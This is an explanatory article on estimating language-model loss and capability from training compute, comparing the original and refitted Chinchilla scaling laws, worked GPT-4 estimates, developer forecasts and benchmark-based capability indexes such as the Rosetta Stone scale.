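Outsiders have the least to guess about fully open projects. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3's training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. The list of texts in Olmo 3's small validation set is also public. Wang and colleagues, who used the set for their own models, report that it has 18,523 documents from sources including C4, the Pile, Reddit, books and a large code collection. *OLMoE* (2024), an earlier project from the institute, shows how the model's loss on named collections of text fell during training.

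These projects are much smaller than the ones forecasters most want to know about. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one thirty-sixth of the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

### A worked estimate for GPT-4

Epoch AI has put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To turn this into a loss, an outsider also needs a number of parameters N and a number of training tokens D. The usual assumption is the Chinchilla rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter. Since C ≈ 6ND, this gives C ≈ 120N², so

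N ≈ √(2 × 10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹, and D = 20N ≈ 8.2 × 10¹².

The estimate therefore describes a model with about 408 billion parameters and 8.2 trillion training tokens. GPT-4's real size may be quite different.

The last step is to put N and D into the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The constants can come from either the original paper or *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the law to data recovered from one of the original paper's graphs.

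| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Penalty for limited size, A/N^α | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Penalty for limited data, B/D^β | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| Estimated loss, nats per token | 1.835 | 1.901 |

The refit's irreducible loss is 0.127 nats higher, but its penalty for limited data is smaller, so the two estimates differ by 0.065 nats.

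That is a large gap, because both curves are nearly flat at this scale. On the original curve, reaching a loss of 1.901 would take only about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth of GPT-4's estimated compute. On the refitted curve, reaching 1.835 would take about 5,000 times GPT-4's compute. If the refit is right, no amount of compute could reach its irreducible loss of 1.817, but the original curve reaches that loss at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

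The gap also matters for benchmark scores. If a token averages four characters, 0.065 nats per token is about 0.024 bits per character. Among the open models that Huang and colleagues tested, a difference of that size corresponded to about three points on the knowledge benchmarks.

### Why the same experiments gave two laws

Both fits describe the same DeepMind models, which shared a corpus and a tokenizer, so differences in corpus or tokenizer can't explain the gap between the fits. The original paper plotted each model as a point whose colour showed its loss. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the points' positions and colours from the graph's file and recovered 245 of at least 400 points. They left five of these out of their fit because their losses were unusually high. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01 nats.

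Besiroglu and colleagues found two problems with the published constants. The first was that the original team's program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which caused it to stop before it had found the best constants. The original team has since confirmed this. The second was that the early stop made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

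The other problem was rounding. The paper reports β as 0.28, but its source files give 0.2849. For a typical run of 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 inflates the penalty for limited data by about 13%. The unrounded constants fit the recovered data much better, but they lower the estimate for GPT-4 to 1.826, further from the refit's estimate. The gap then corresponds to about 19 times the compute on the original curve, instead of 12.

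The unrounded constants can fit well and still give a very different answer for GPT-4 because GPT-4 is far outside the range of the experiments. The table compares the two curves at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute | Original fit, unrounded | Refit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP, within the experiments | 2.297 | 2.306 | 0.008 |
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 (estimated) | 1.826 | 1.901 | 0.074 |

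Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own small models. They point out that extrapolating two scaling laws far enough amounts to comparing two estimates of irreducible loss. The refit's estimate of E for the Chinchilla data has a standard error of 0.03 nats, nearly half the gap between the two estimates for GPT-4.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers also left out details needed to reproduce the work.

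The Chinchilla paper's advice on dividing compute between parameters and training tokens has held up better than its predicted losses. The original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the paper's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis in other ways and also found the advice robust. A developer can therefore rely on the law to divide a compute budget, even if its loss predictions aren't accurate enough for outsiders to use.

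### Other things the outsider does not know

The estimate for GPT-4 also assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. But *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that many developers train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run. The compute figure is an estimate too. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the loss in nats per token.

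| Assumption | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.835 | 1.901 |
| 5 tokens per parameter | 1.847 | 1.903 |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 1.830 | 1.905 |
| 500 tokens per parameter | 1.833 | 1.916 |
| A third of the compute | 1.861 | 1.919 |
| Three times the compute | 1.813 | 1.886 |

Changing any single assumption moves either estimate by at most about 0.03 nats, which is less than half the gap between the two fits. The ratio of tokens to parameters matters little here because loss rises only slightly when a model is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size for its compute budget. Meta found that loss near this best size became even less sensitive to model size as compute grew. Its scaling law recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest model, but given this low sensitivity, Meta was comfortable choosing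 405 billion parameters.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters matters more when it is extreme. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The refitted law predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026 nats, and the original law predicts a gap of 0.057 nats. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. An outsider who knew only the two models' compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter for both would have estimated the same loss for each.

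Even when outsiders know a model's true size and number of training tokens, the loss they infer depends on which scaling law they use. Meta published both figures for its largest Llama 3 model, so outsiders don't have to guess the compute or the ratio of tokens to parameters, but the original law gives a loss of 1.819 and the refit gives 1.893.

Both figures are in nats per token of Chinchilla's tokenizer, on a corpus like Chinchilla's, so neither is the loss that Meta would measure. Changing the tokenizer alone can change the loss much more than any assumption in the table. On a sample of English text, Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94. If a model scored 1.90 nats per token with Llama 2's tokenizer, one that predicted the text equally well with Llama 3's would score about 2.36.

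The corpus also matters, because OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on code, which made up only 4% of Chinchilla's training mixture. Even if the estimate of 1.90 were exactly right for text like Chinchilla's, it would be of little use for predicting where GPT-4 should appear on OpenAI's graph.

The Chinchilla law describes dense models, and OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4 is dense. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters active for each token count towards 6ND, but the inactive ones also help to lower the loss, so it is unclear which parameter count an outsider should put into the law.

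### Forecasts that used loss

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, depended heavily on the exact form of the Chinchilla law. It estimated how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the judge needs more text, the model could plausibly do longer tasks as well as a person.

The connection with loss comes from the reducible part. If E really is the entropy of human text, L − E is the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gets for telling human text from the model's. To be 100 times as likely to be right as wrong, starting from even odds, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats of evidence. The number of tokens needed is therefore about

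4.6 / (L − E).

For GPT-4's estimated compute, the original fit gives a reducible loss of 0.145 and the refit gives 0.084. An ideal judge would need about 32 tokens under the original fit and 55 under the refit to tell GPT-4's writing from a person's. Real judges are less efficient and would need more. The refit gives GPT-4 a higher total loss but makes its writing look harder to distinguish from a person's, because it attributes more of the loss to the text itself (E). Correcting E can therefore change such a forecast considerably, even if the models haven't changed.

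Developers can make better forecasts because they can measure losses on their own smaller models. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. It first fitted a straight line relating compute to the log-probability of the correct answers, using models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating log-probability to accuracy. The final model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

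For the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokenizer. The forecast's success suggests that log-probabilities on the benchmark's answers can sometimes predict accuracy across such changes. But this was a fairly easy test. The finished model scored 96.9% after further training, and the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at that level, so even a sizeable error in the predicted log-probability would hardly change the predicted score.

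OpenAI skipped the loss when it predicted GPT-4's programming ability. It fitted a power law directly to the rate at which smaller models solved HumanEval problems:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most of the groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This method, too, required results from smaller models that OpenAI had trained in the same way as GPT-4.

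### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Inferring a loss from compute is especially misleading when a developer changes how it divides its effort between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes this partly to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training.

This broke a long pattern. Each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining.

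An outsider who ranked the two models by compute would have put GPT-4.5 first. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and their estimates give the opposite order:

| Model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
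| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |

The label "high" means the model ran at a setting that allows more reasoning before it answers. GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5, about as much as the best available models were improving each year. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, is slightly ahead of GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 may have the lower pretraining loss, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not published losses for the two models on the same text. If GPT-4.5's loss is lower, the outsider's inference about loss was right, and the mistake was to treat loss as a measure of the finished model's ability.

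That mistake would have mattered less in 2023. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said the model's exam performance seemed to come mainly from pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the base model and the further-trained version did equally well on average. GPT-4's pretraining loss was therefore a better guide to the released product's abilities than GPT-5's would be.

"Training compute" can also mean several things. Epoch counts only the final run, including the later stages of training. It thinks developing GPT-5, including all the experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to using more training compute for GPT-6, once it had worked out how to scale the later stages productively.

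### Using benchmark scores instead of loss

Outsiders can avoid inferring loss by working directly from benchmark scores, which they can obtain for both closed and open models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* did this with about 100 public models. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues assumed that a few underlying abilities account for a model's scores on many tasks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities.

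In a made-up example, one model family needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain level of ability and another needs 3 × 10²³. If the second family needs three times as much compute at every level, a single curve can describe both families once researchers adjust for this. Compute can then rank models within a family, but comparing models across families also requires knowing how efficiently each family uses compute. A scaling law borrowed from Chinchilla ignores that difference in efficiency.

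This approach takes little compute because the researcher doesn't need to train any models. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from smaller models. They also used scores on simpler benchmarks to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Predicting a future model's performance from compute still requires an estimate of its family's efficiency, which may change if the developer changes its data or training method.

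Ho and colleagues did not use compute at all when they built their scale. They gave each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(c − d))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 5, GPT-5 would score about 78% and GPT-4.5 about 18%.

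The researchers chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models, which cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. If two models had no benchmark in common, the researchers could still compare them through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change any predicted score, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch applies the same method, with different units and continuously updated data, in its public Epoch Capabilities Index.

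There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' scale measures something useful beyond the benchmarks themselves. The research group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. Models' scores on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test.

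The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which the researchers acknowledge is not true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Two models with the same index could therefore perform quite differently on a particular task, just as two models with the same average loss can.

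Problems with the scores also affect the index. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested models with different prompts or software, so some differences between models may reflect the test setup. Few models have scored well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Developers can also raise a model's index without improving its general ability by training it on problems that resemble the tests. The index compares models from competing developers, including Google DeepMind, which funded the research and employed two of its five authors.

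Finally, the index rates a finished system at a particular setting, so it combines the effects of pretraining, later training and the amount of reasoning the model does before answering. It gives an outsider good reason to think GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, but doesn't show which has the better base model.
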